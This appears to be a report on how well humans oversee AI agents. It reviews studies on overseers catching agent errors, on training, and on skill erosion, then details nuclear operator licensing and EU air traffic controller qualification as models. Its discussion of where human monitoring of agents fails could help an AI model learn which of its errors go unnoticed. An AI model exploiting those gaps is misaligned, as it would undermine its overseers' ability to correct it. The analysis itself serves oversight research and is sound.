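Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It found that experienced users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more. New users interrupt in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, is to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent and have better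 instincts for when to step in.

This reading is reasonable, but the data can't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of mistakes, because Anthropic counted interruptions and had no count of the agent's mistakes. At a rate of 9%, an experienced user interrupts 90 times in 1,000 turns. If the 32% applies to this user, at most 29 of those interruptions correct something. Twenty-nine corrections would cover nearly all of the agent's mistakes if it made 30, but only about a tenth if it made 300.

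Part of the increase may also come from users giving up step-by-step approval, which leaves interrupting as the only way to stop a bad step. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may have been better at it from the start.

Familiarity with agents did not prevent wrong answers in the first study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, used one that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could watch, correct and redirect the agent throughout.

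The researchers then looked for a better way to display the agent's work. Their final design listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another twelve people tested it and found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their judgements were hardly more accurate (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only twelve participants, the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a company shouldn't assume that overseers who work faster and more confidently with a new tool are catching more errors.

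People who wrongly accepted an answer often defended the decision by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent's work nearly always looks reasonable in outline. In Ryo's laboratory, for example, the description "averaged the flies' speeds" would also have sounded reasonable.

### Whether training reviewers works

Medical journals have tested whether expertise and training help people catch failures with randomised trials. Peer review is close to an overseer's final decision about whether to accept a result, because the reviewer reads finished research and looks for reasons not to believe it. According to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, 68% of reviewers in one survey thought formal training would be useful.

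Training and feedback for peer reviewers had no effect on the quality of their reviews in the combined results of four trials, with 616 reviewers in total. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports this analysis. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, by Schroter and colleagues, some reviewers received face-to-face training or a self-study package, and others followed the journal's usual process. The trials at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tested training, mentoring, and sending reviewers the editor's rating of their work. Trained reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript and untrained reviewers spent 109, a small difference given that individual times varied by more than an hour.

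This doesn't prove that training is useless, because the margin of error was fairly wide, the trials' results differed considerably, and all four trials were at high risk of bias from reviewers dropping out. The combined measure also covered the quality of the whole review, which can improve through better organisation even if the reviewer finds no more errors. But *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* also gives little reason to expect that training helps reviewers find errors. It cites evidence that reviewers miss mistakes that researchers deliberately introduced, and that their performance can decline with time. It suggests that people who have reached the stage of reviewing may be too far into their careers to learn how to do it.

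Another explanation is that the training was too short and too general. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) tested more substantial training. Over four years, the study randomly assigned every new reviewer at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive either written guidance alone or the same guidance plus a mentor. The mentor, an experienced reviewer with a record of good reviews, discussed each of the newcomer's first three manuscripts with them. The combined analysis, which includes a mentoring programme of this kind at the same journal, still found no benefit overall.

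These findings apply only partly to overseers. Both jobs involve judging whether a method supports a conclusion, but a journal reviewer usually has only the manuscript, while an overseer can demand the logs, open the data and rerun the experiment. Reviewers also seldom learn which errors they missed. The trials are therefore a good reason to doubt that a workshop on "critical review" would improve an overseer's detection rate, but they are weaker evidence about intensive practice at finding the specific faults that agents produce.

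Airport screeners already get that sort of practice. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether they missed it. This gives screeners quick, specific feedback many times over, which none of the journal programmes offered. But screeners look for objects with a fairly stable appearance and decide in seconds. Overseers could practise in a similar way on faults that recur in much the same form, such as a reported score that is the best of ten seeds, but a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence looks different every time and may take an afternoon to spot.

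*Looks Fine to Me* gives the only direct sign here that feedback helps people review an agent's work. Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent failures in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51.4% in the next round. The share who made any extra check barely changed, from about 92% to 91%. Their checks seem to have improved, and they got better at reading the results. The share who recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%.

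Every participant saw their results, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practising on three tasks. Suspicion may also explain some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap, so they checked harder in the second round. In a company, a reviewer who expects traps might also send back more work that is sound. Participants' average confidence on the silent failures fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. The second round directly followed the first, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted a week.

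### Whether overseers keep the skills they need

If subject knowledge and coding skill help people catch faults, a company has to worry about where the next generation of overseers will get them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, with industrial plants in mind. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company automates the routine part of a job and leaves a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
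2. Taking over requires skill, and also an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing.
3. People used to get both from doing the routine work. Without it, both fade.
4. The failures that remain are the ones the automation couldn't handle, so they tend to be unusual and difficult.
5. The more the system can do, the less prepared the person is at the moment they are needed.

Bainbridge also explained why a company might not notice the problem. The first people to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand and could draw on that experience for years, but their successors would never have had it.

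Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is now happening with AI agents. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, and the argument depends on the third step, which is a claim about fact. It could be true of plant operators and false of researchers, who still choose the experiments and read the results. (Nuclear operators and air traffic controllers have to keep practising to stay qualified, so their regulators evidently take the step seriously.)

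The best experiments test whether people acquire skills while using AI, rather than whether they lose skills they already have. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who knew Python, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

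The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation and was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer needs most. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to running into errors and having to resolve them alone.

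Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six styles of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three styles where people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. People who had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it had the highest average. But participants chose their own style, and people who ask for explanations may learn more under any conditions.

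One trial found the opposite overall result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those given access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The benefit went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same kind of user learned in both trials. Handing the thinking over to AI seems to be what harms learning, although neither trial randomly assigned people to do so.

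It is easier to hand over the thinking to an agent than to a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them each change and summarised what it did.

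Among the students in that study who had an agent, beginners handed in games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. This may be the study's most useful finding for a company choosing overseers, because a manager who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told the two groups apart. A manager would presumably have the same problem with a research team in which everyone's agent produces competent-looking experiments.

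These studies lasted hours or days, and most of the participants were learning something new. They don't show whether an engineer with ten years' experience becomes worse at finding faults after a year of delegating. The evidence on that is mainly engineers' own accounts. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, along with 53 interviews. Some feared what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that using Claude may erode. One missed the knowledge they used to gain from debugging by hand, when they learned how the system worked even from documents that didn't solve the problem.

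Others were unworried. One engineer admitted to losing skills but said those skills were no longer needed and could be relearned. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". This engineer belongs to the first generation Bainbridge described, who supervise automation with skills they gained by doing the work themselves.

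The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer. A broader survey of software practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), found that 64% named loss of skill as a problem with AI tools, and the same share named reduced understanding of the code. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were bad at judging whether they had missed a fault in the last ten minutes, so people's reports of how their skills have changed over a year deserve some caution, as they could overstate or understate the change.

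The amount of practice people get has clearly declined. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good for productivity, but the decline in practice is also the first step of Bainbridge's argument.

### Which knowledge to look for in an overseer

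The evidence that expertise helps people catch failures is strongest for subject knowledge, provided that "subject" means the particular work under review. The beginners and experts in *Looks Fine to Me* differed in how well they knew the language the agent was writing, and Ryo knew what a walking fly looks like on a plot. For the invented data filter, the equivalent is knowing what web pages look like, how much scores vary between seeds and what else could raise a mathematics score. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that could prove cause and effect, but several kinds of evidence agree. A plausible explanation is that people who know the subject can predict where a fault would be and recognise it when a test exposes it.

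Experience with agents helps people get work out of them. There is no good evidence that it helps people notice when the work is wrong, and the one study that measured both found no connection. If a company has to choose who reviews the filter, it should pick an expert in training data who is new to agents over a heavy user of agents who is new to training data. The choice could be different for handling security alerts, because the subject of that work is how agents behave.

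Practice with feedback is the most promising form of training and the least tested. I think it probably works, but a doubled success rate in one small study with no comparison group is not enough evidence to certify anyone. A company that trains its overseers this way would need to test them afterwards on faults they haven't seen before. The test would also need to include enough sound work to show whether they have learned to recognise faults or just flag more work as faulty.

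## How nuclear power qualifies reactor operators

American nuclear power companies have control-room staff practise on simulated failures, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then tests the staff without telling them which failures to expect. The industry has therefore long used the kind of practice with feedback that looked promising for overseers.

The NRC's two main licences are for reactor operators, who may work the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other operators. The legal requirements are in Title 10, Part 55 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) gives the details of the examination. The current version, Revision 12, has applied to all examinations since 17 March 2022, according to the NRC's *Regulations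 and Guidance*. This section explains the steps by following an invented trainee, Ana, who works at a plant with a pressurised-water reactor.

### Before the examination

Ana can't apply on her own. Her employer must certify that she has finished its training, show that it needs another operator, and ask the NRC to examine her. A doctor must find her fit for the work. Part 55 doesn't require a degree, but it does require evidence that she has made at least five significant control manipulations that changed the reactor's power or its reactivity (how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away). She can make them on a simulator of her plant, or at the real controls with a licensed operator present and directing her.

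Her class typically lasts up to 18 months. Her employer can design it by the systems approach to training, which Part 55 defines in five steps. For one of an operator's many tasks, they might look like this:

1. **Analyse the job.** Operators must respond when the large pumps that push water through the reactor lose their own cooling.
2. **Derive learning objectives.** After training, Ana should recognise the loss from her instruments and stop the affected pump before it overheats.
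3. **Design and give the training.** She has a lesson on how the cooling system serves the pumps, then an exercise on the simulator.
4. **Check that the trainee has mastered the objective.** An instructor fails the cooling without warning and watches what she does.
5. **Revise the training in the light of job performance.** If licensed operators turn out to be slow to stop the pump in a real event, the instructors change the lesson.

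In the fifth step, instructors have to find out how their former students perform at work, which sets this method apart from an ordinary course with a test at the end. If the NRC has approved the programme, the employer can certify that Ana completed it instead of sending details of every course.

### The written examination

Applicants used to take a separate, generic examination on fundamentals such as reactor physics and thermodynamics. Revision 12 moved those topics into the plant-specific paper, and the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) presents the change as an efficiency measure. Ana must now pass three things:

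| | New reactor operator | New senior operator |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | 75 questions in 6 hours | The operator paper plus 25 senior questions, in 9 hours |
| Pass mark for the paper | 80% (60 correct) | 80% overall (80 correct) and 70% on the senior questions (18 correct) |
| Simulator test | Two or three scenarios of 1 to 1.5 hours each | Two or three scenarios of 1 to 1.5 hours each |
| Walk-through | 15 tasks | 15 tasks |

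Without the separate 70% rule, a senior applicant who answered all 75 general questions correctly could pass with only five correct answers on the 25 senior questions. A good score on one part of the examination also can't make up for failing another.

The questions come from a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities that operators need. The NRC publishes separate catalogues for pressurised-water reactors, boiling-water reactors and the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design. A typical entry names a plant system or an emergency and something the operator must know or be able to do about it. Experts have rated how important each entry is to safe operation.

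The NRC outlines each exam by drawing entries at random from the catalogue, in set proportions for plant systems, emergencies, administrative rules and theory. A question writer then turns each entry into a question about the particular plant. If the draw picks the effect of losing cooling water on the main reactor pumps, Ana might read about a leak at her plant, with four instrument readings, and have to identify the action the procedure requires. Because the entries are drawn at random, the writer can't choose whatever is easiest to ask about or whatever the class covered best.

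The exam only samples the material, so luck still affects who passes. Assuming that questions are independent draws and that applicants don't guess, an applicant who knows 75% of the material has about a one-in-five chance of reaching 60 correct answers, and one who knows 85% has about a nine-in-ten chance. The pass mark separates strong applicants from weak ones fairly well, but it can't reliably separate those whose knowledge is close to the mark.

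NRC examiners or their contractors once wrote every examination. The employer may now write, supervise and mark the written paper, and prepare the simulator and walk-through tests, if the NRC approves them first. This tempts the employer to teach its trainees the answers, so the NRC bars anyone with detailed knowledge of the examination from coaching applicants, supervising their practice or signing off their training. In the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of industry questions and the agency's answers, one company complains that this rule forces it to employ too many instructors and asks whether it could rely on their integrity instead. The NRC replies that a general change is unlikely. It also refuses to let companies reuse simulator scenarios the next day, even if the first applicants sign a confidentiality agreement.

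The NRC reviews the work of the companies' question writers but doesn't certify the writers. Each of its regional offices must prepare at least one complete examination a year so that its own examiners stay in practice.

### The simulator test and the walk-through

For the simulator test, Ana joins a crew in a copy of her plant's control room. The crew has five to ten minutes to check the plant's condition before equipment starts to fail. An instructor plays everyone outside the room, from maintenance staff to plant management. The examiners generally ask no questions during a scenario, so it helps if Ana says aloud what she sees and why she is acting.

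Operators work in crews, but the test has to judge Ana individually. The NRC warns applicants about two rules that prevent a strong crew from getting a weak applicant through. If Ana recognises a crewmate's bad decision but doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that she agrees with it. If she starts to make a mistake and a crewmate stops her, the mistake counts against her as if she had completed it.

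Each scenario includes critical tasks, and the examiners agree in advance what would count as failing one. NUREG-1021 gives an example of a flawed standard: "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ". An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero before starting the pump and still meet the standard. A usable version also has to state the pressure by which the pump must be running.

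The walk-through tests Ana alone. She carries out or simulates 15 tasks, most in the control room or simulator and the rest in the plant. She can consult the procedures and diagrams that operators normally use, but she has to know some emergency actions by heart. In some tasks the usual method doesn't work, and she has to find the alternative in the plant's procedures. If she asks the examiner to double-check a step the way a colleague would, the examiner acknowledges the request whether the step is right or wrong.

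Ana has to finish within a fixed time on tasks where speed matters to safety. On other tasks, she gets at least twice as long as the task took when the company tried it out, so the examiner doesn't penalise her for being careful. The examiner can also ask follow-up questions to help show whether she understood the task or merely followed the steps.

Ana hears the official result about 30 days after all the examinations are complete. If she fails, she can reapply after two months. She must wait six months after a second failure and two years after any later one. Each time she reapplies, her employer must describe the extra training she has had and certify that she is ready.

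### What the simulator must reproduce

The quality of a simulator test depends on the quality of the simulator. The standard kind, which Part 55 calls a plant-referenced simulator, models one plant's systems and control consoles and lets operators use that plant's procedures. It must respond to the operator's actions as the real plant would during normal operation, sudden changes and the accidents it was designed to represent.

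Part 55 also lists 27 operations and failures that the simulator must be able to run if they apply to the plant's design. They include starting up and shutting down, large and small leaks of cooling water, loss of electrical power, a stuck control rod and a faulty instrument. If Ana uses the simulator for her five control manipulations, its model must match the most recent load of fuel in the real reactor, which behaves differently as its fuel changes.

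The plant's owner has to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies it finds. It must also show the NRC any performance test failures it hasn't yet fixed, so that an examiner can tell whether a strange reading came from the scenario or from a fault in the simulator. Under NRC guidance, if Ana suspects a simulator fault, she should trust her instruments and act as though she were in the plant, unless the examiner directs otherwise.

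### Keeping the licence

A US reactor operator's licence covers one facility and only the controls it names. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves their employer or no longer needs it for their job. If the operator moves to a similar plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can waive some or all of the examination, but only if they have extensive recent experience, a good record and knowledge of the new plant's procedures.

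To remain active, the operator must also stand at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every quarter. On those shifts she must fill a position that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties; just being in the control room doesn't count. If she falls short, she must work 40 hours under a licensed operator in the job she is returning to, tour the whole plant and take part in all the shift handovers that its procedures require. Her employer then certifies that her qualifications are current.

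An operator who has worked recent shifts has practised the ordinary job, but she may not have faced an emergency during them. Requalification also covers emergencies. It runs in consecutive cycles of at most 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. In the standard programme, operators practise 12 of the 27 listed events every year, including leaks of cooling water and loss of power, and the other 15 every two years. The NRC can approve a different programme if the company developed it using the systems approach to training.

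The employer normally runs these tests, but the NRC can run them instead. When it does, the operating test usually consists of two one-hour simulator scenarios and five walk-through tasks. If Ana fails, the NRC can require more training, and evidence that she has completed it, before she returns to licensed work.

These rules may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC has proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The proposal would amend Part 55, among other regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order called for final rules within 18 months, which put the deadline in November 2026.

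### What the Three Mile Island inquiries found

Many of these requirements date from the years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the second reactor's cooling system opened and failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel suggested the valve was shut, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

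The emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and concluded that the system had too much water. Their training had stressed the danger of filling that tank completely, so they cut back the emergency flow. About half of the reactor's core eventually melted.

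President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the operators' training had prepared them for normal running but not for a serious accident. Even senior operators didn't understand enough to make sense of what they saw. Their training simulator couldn't show the water level in the pressuriser rising while the pressure fell, the combination that misled them during the accident.

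The commission also found that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency flow in the same way eighteen months earlier, after a similar valve stuck open. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A second inquiry, which the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC, agreed that the operators had made mistakes but put much of the blame on poor training, poor procedures, misleading instruments and the design of the control room.

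The commission's findings cast doubt on the licensing examination itself. Three Mile Island's training met the NRC's standards, and its applicants had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations. Applicants could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on their overall average.

In 1980 the NRC raised the examination's overall pass mark from 70% to 80%, required at least 70% in each section, and added questions on heat transfer and fluid flow. It also required a technical adviser on each shift. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in late 1979, partly to improve training and share lessons from incidents. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to write rules on training and simulators, and the agency rewrote Part 55 in 1987.

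Several parts of Ana's examination relate closely to what went wrong. She must practise on a simulator that behaves like her own plant, including in accidents. Question writers draw on reports of real incidents, so an event like the one at Davis-Besse can appear in the exam. Part 55 also requires applicants to know how control and safety systems can fail, knowledge an operator needs in order to doubt an indicator light.

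### Whether the examination predicts good work

Most applicants pass the new examination, but the pass rate is hard to interpret. Employers put forward only people they have certified as ready, usually after a practice examination near the end of the class. A high pass rate could therefore mean that the training is good, that employers hold back weak trainees, or that the test is easy.

There is little evidence that people who score higher make better operators, and such evidence would be hard to get. People who fail don't work the controls, so nobody can compare their performance with that of people who passed. Serious accidents are rare and crews handle them together, which makes it hard to judge individual operators by them. The NRC reviews an operator's record, including any violations, before renewing a licence, but a record without violations may only mean that nothing difficult happened.

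The main argument for the examination is instead that it resembles the job. The questions come from an analysis of what operators do, and applicants perform those tasks in the simulator. I find this persuasive for the simulator test but less so for the written paper, since an operator can know how a valve fails and still misread one under stress. Three Mile Island is a warning against relying too much on this argument, because the old examination also covered the job as its writers understood it. Operators with above-average scores were still unprepared for an event that neither the examination nor the simulator covered.

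That was a single accident under an easier examination than today's, so it doesn't show that current scores are uninformative. American nuclear power's safety record since 1979 can't settle the question either, because the industry changed its equipment, procedures and management as well as its training.

### Matching the requirements to the plant

Ana's requirements suit a large reactor that depends on its operators in some emergencies. Part 55 sets lighter requirements for smaller facilities. An operator at a research reactor needs only four hours of active work a quarter to stay current and, after a lapse, six hours under supervision instead of 40. Even at a large plant, a senior operator who only handles fuel takes a shorter examination.

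Part 53, an alternative set of rules for new commercial reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, takes the principle much further. The NRC created it so that companies could license designs that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. Some of these designs are meant to stay safe through physical effects alone. For example, the reaction may slow down as the fuel heats up, while the remaining heat escapes through the reactor's walls without a pump.

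Part 53 uses the term "self-reliant-mitigation facility" for a plant that can limit the consequences of an accident without anyone acting. For a plant to qualify, its owner must show that the design meets the safety limits without human help and that its backup layers of protection don't depend on human help either. A credible human mistake also must not be able to disable the protective features. Three Mile Island shows why this last condition matters, because its emergency pumps started automatically but the operators could still cut them back.

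At a self-reliant-mitigation facility, generally licensed reactor operators can take the place of people like Ana. They are "generally licensed" because the regulation itself licenses anyone who holds the job and meets its conditions, so they don't apply to the NRC individually. They must still be trained and pass their employer's initial and requalification examinations, under an NRC-approved programme. Their job still includes monitoring the reactor, shutting it down when necessary and carrying out the emergency plan.

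Although generally licensed operators hold a lighter licence, the NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance for the agency's own reviewers, groups them with senior operators for administrative duties. Both need to know the limits in the plant's licence and the reasons for them, how to get permission for a change, and how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure. All operators should also understand the physics and chemistry of their reactor, so that they can diagnose an event nobody described to them.

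The NRC expects examinations under Part 53 to be smaller than Ana's because safety will depend less on operators. The NRC doesn't set a standard number of questions or scenarios. Each company analyses the jobs at its own plant, lists the knowledge and abilities they require, and decides which to test and how. A specialist in training, workplace psychology or human factors has to judge whether each method suits what it measures. A written test can show whether someone knows a theory, but examiners can judge some skills only by watching the person use them.

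To choose what to test, the company can ask experts to rate every task on factors such as frequency, difficulty and importance. Averaging these ratings could be dangerous. On a five-point scale, a rare emergency action might score 1 for frequency, 4 for difficulty and 5 for importance, while a routine check scores 5, 2 and 3. Both average 3.3, although only the first is vital in an accident. The NRC asks for a table that shows each factor separately. The company must also document what it left out and why, which gives the reviewer a chance to notice a missing emergency task.

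The argument for smaller examinations is sound only if the safety analysis they depend on is correct. If a plant has no emergency pump, testing people on emergency pumps wastes their time, and if nobody needs to act in the first hours of an accident, there is less reason to demand quick reactions. But new designs have little operating history against which to check the analysis, and the experts who rate the tasks may never have seen the plant run. The NRC guards against errors in the analysis by requiring operators to understand the automatic and passive safety features and the equipment and actions that back them up.

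In May 2026, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for plants, such as microreactors, whose accidents would do little harm. Part 57 would require less of operators because of this low risk, whereas Part 53 does so when the applicant proves that the plant can manage an accident without them.

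## How air traffic control qualifies controllers

Air traffic controllers take their final test at work, handling real aircraft while an assessor sits beside them. The nuclear licensing examination uses a simulator instead, because it would be unsafe to cause an accident in a working reactor to test how the operators respond.

Regulation (EU) 2015/340 governs controllers' licences in the European Union. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes it with guidance on how to meet it, and much of the current wording has applied since 4 August 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) amends it again. A few changes took effect on 13 May 2026, and the rest will apply from 1 January 2029. To work in an airport's control tower, an invented trainee named Pavel would go through the following steps.

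### From the classroom to live traffic

Trainee controllers begin at a certified training organisation. EASA's *ATCO.D.010 Composition of initial training* divides initial training into basic training and rating training, which prepares trainees for one kind of control work. Under the 2029 rules, basic training will cover eight subjects, including aviation law, meteorology, navigation and human factors. Rating training for a tower will add airports and emergencies. Trainees will need to score 75% in the theory examinations and show on a simulator that they can, for example, resolve a conflict between two aircraft and manage their own workload.

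Pavel can then apply for a student licence. EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence* requires him to be at least 18, have finished his initial training within the past 12 months, hold a medical certificate and speak the necessary languages well enough. The licence lets him handle real traffic, but only when supervised by an on-the-job training instructor. If he waits more than a year to start, a training organisation must first check that he still meets the standard.

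Pavel does the rest of his training at one air traffic control unit, in his case an airport tower. EASA's *ATCO.D.045 Composition of unit training* describes a transitional phase, sometimes a simulator phase, and then on-the-job training. The training organisation has to list the emergencies that could arise in that job at that unit. Pavel practises them mainly on a simulator, with the checklists that controllers use at work. He also studies human factors, including the limits of automation and the danger of rule-breaking that becomes common practice. The pass mark for the unit's theory examinations must be at least 75%.

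During on-the-job training, Pavel gives instructions to real pilots. A rule reproduced in the Norwegian aviation authority Luftfartstilsynet's checklist for training organisations requires the instructor to have exactly the same information as the trainee and the means to intervene immediately. If Pavel is about to send an aircraft across a runway where another is landing, the instructor can see the danger as early as Pavel can and take over. An AI company could give an experienced overseer the same logs as a trainee and the power to stop the agent. That would work well if the agent opened the wrong folder, but less well if it ran a flawed experiment, since neither person may notice the flaw until much later.

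At the end of this phase, an assessor watches Pavel work under normal conditions. The assessor can add a simulator session or an oral examination to cover situations that may not arise that day, such as fog or snow clearance. Under EASA's guidance, an oral examination should show that controllers know why they should do something as well as what to do. If Pavel passes, he can exchange his student licence for a full one.

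### What the licence covers

A controller's licence contains several entries that narrow down what its holder may do. Suppose that Pavel's unit trained him only to direct aircraft on the ground:

| Entry | What it specifies | On Pavel's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The type of control | Aerodrome control, for traffic at and around an airport |
| Rating endorsement | An additional skill or type of equipment within that rating | Surveillance, so he may use radar and similar systems |
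| Unit endorsement | The sectors or working positions at one unit | The tower at his airport, ground control only |

A controller whose rating covers landings can't clear an aircraft to land unless their unit endorsement also covers landings. They must complete the training for that position before their unit can assign them to it.

There are five ratings: one for aerodrome control, two for approach control (aircraft arriving and departing) and two for area control (aircraft between airports). Approach and area control each have one rating for working with surveillance equipment and one for working without it. Controllers who normally use radar don't need the rating for working without it just to handle a radar failure, although their unit should train them for such a failure. They do need that rating if the unit's contingency plan is to continue the service without radar.

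If Pavel moves to another airport, he keeps his rating but needs a new unit endorsement. He has to complete that unit's course and pass its assessment, though the training organisation may shorten the course because he already holds the rating. Much of what he knows is local, such as the taxiway layout, the unit's procedures and its agreements with neighbouring units. EASA applies the same reasoning to remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras, so a controller who serves three airports from one remote centre should have three unit endorsements.

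US figures give some idea of how much controllers have to relearn when they change facilities. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a National Academies review that Congress requested, looked at controllers who started at a small facility and later moved to a busier one. In fiscal year 2018, they took an average of 1.4 years to certify at the first facility and 1.6 years at the second. The second job was harder, so not all of that time went on local knowledge. But if controllers needed mostly general skill, those who had already certified once would presumably have needed much less time. Overseers of AI research agents likewise seem to catch faults best when they know the particular work under review.

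### Keeping the endorsement

The organisation that runs a unit has to write a unit competence scheme, which sets out how its controllers stay qualified, and the aviation authority has to approve it. The regulation sets outer limits and leaves the unit to choose figures within them:

| Requirement | Limit in the regulation |
|---|---|
| How long a unit endorsement lasts | At most three years |
| Longest break from the work | At most 90 days |
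| Minimum working hours | Chosen by the unit and counted over a period of at most 12 months |
| Assessment before renewal | Normally in the last three months before expiry |
| Review of the scheme itself | At least every three years |

An endorsement can last three years, which is a long time to rely on a single assessment. EASA therefore expects units to monitor controllers' competence in other ways as well if an endorsement lasts longer than 12 months. A unit should assess whether extending the period is safe before doing so.

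The minimum hours should be the same for everyone with the same endorsement at a unit, and the unit must record how long each controller works. If Pavel's unit requires 100 hours a year and he becomes an instructor, he can count at most 50 hours of instructing and must spend the rest controlling traffic himself. The rule seems to be based on the idea that supervising someone else preserves only part of the skill. If the same holds for research, overseers who only review agents' work would slowly lose the ability to do that work themselves, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

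Controllers' refresher training covers standard procedures, human factors, and abnormal and emergency situations. Like reactor operators, controllers practise emergencies on a simulator or in another simulated setting, where an assessor can also test them.

Conversion training prepares controllers for a change in their working environment. If Pavel's tower replaces its paper flight strips with a screen, the unit first assesses how the change could affect safety. If the assessment finds that controllers need training, the training organisation decides how long the course should be, how to teach it and how to test the controllers. Small changes may need no course. An AI company would face a similar decision about training each time it gave its overseers a new model to supervise.

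Before the endorsement expires, an assessor has to confirm that Pavel is still competent. In a dedicated assessment, the assessor tells him in advance and sits with him while he works. In a continuous assessment, the assessor observes his ordinary work over a longer period, so he has less opportunity to behave well only for the test. An assessor who hasn't seen enough of his ordinary work should do a dedicated assessment before certifying him. Assessors look at how he plans traffic, sets priorities, talks to pilots and treats risk, among other things. At a unit with a busy season, the assessment should reflect the heavier traffic.

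Under EASA's guidance, if Pavel fails, he shouldn't work under that endorsement until he passes, though the unit may let him repeat only the part he failed. If he lets the endorsement expire, he must complete the unit's course again. After four years away from a type of control, he would also need to have his basic competence in it reassessed before returning to on-the-job training.

### Stopping when in doubt

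Under EASA's *Regulation (EU) 2015/340*, controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and tell their employer immediately. The regulation calls this "provisional inability". The employer can also declare it if it has doubts about a controller. EASA gives three kinds of grounds:

- the influence of alcohol, drugs or similar substances
- injury, illness, fatigue or stress, including stress after a serious incident
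- failure to meet the unit's competence requirements, for example because the controller has worked too few hours.

The first two are meant for short absences, generally until the next shift and no longer than seven days, so that the controller can see a specialist doctor. A controller who falls short of the competence requirements must follow the return-to-work procedure in the unit's scheme.

The employer's procedures must be objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. The competence scheme must also ensure fair treatment of controllers whose endorsements the unit can't extend. These protections matter because controllers who expect punishment have a reason to hide their doubts.

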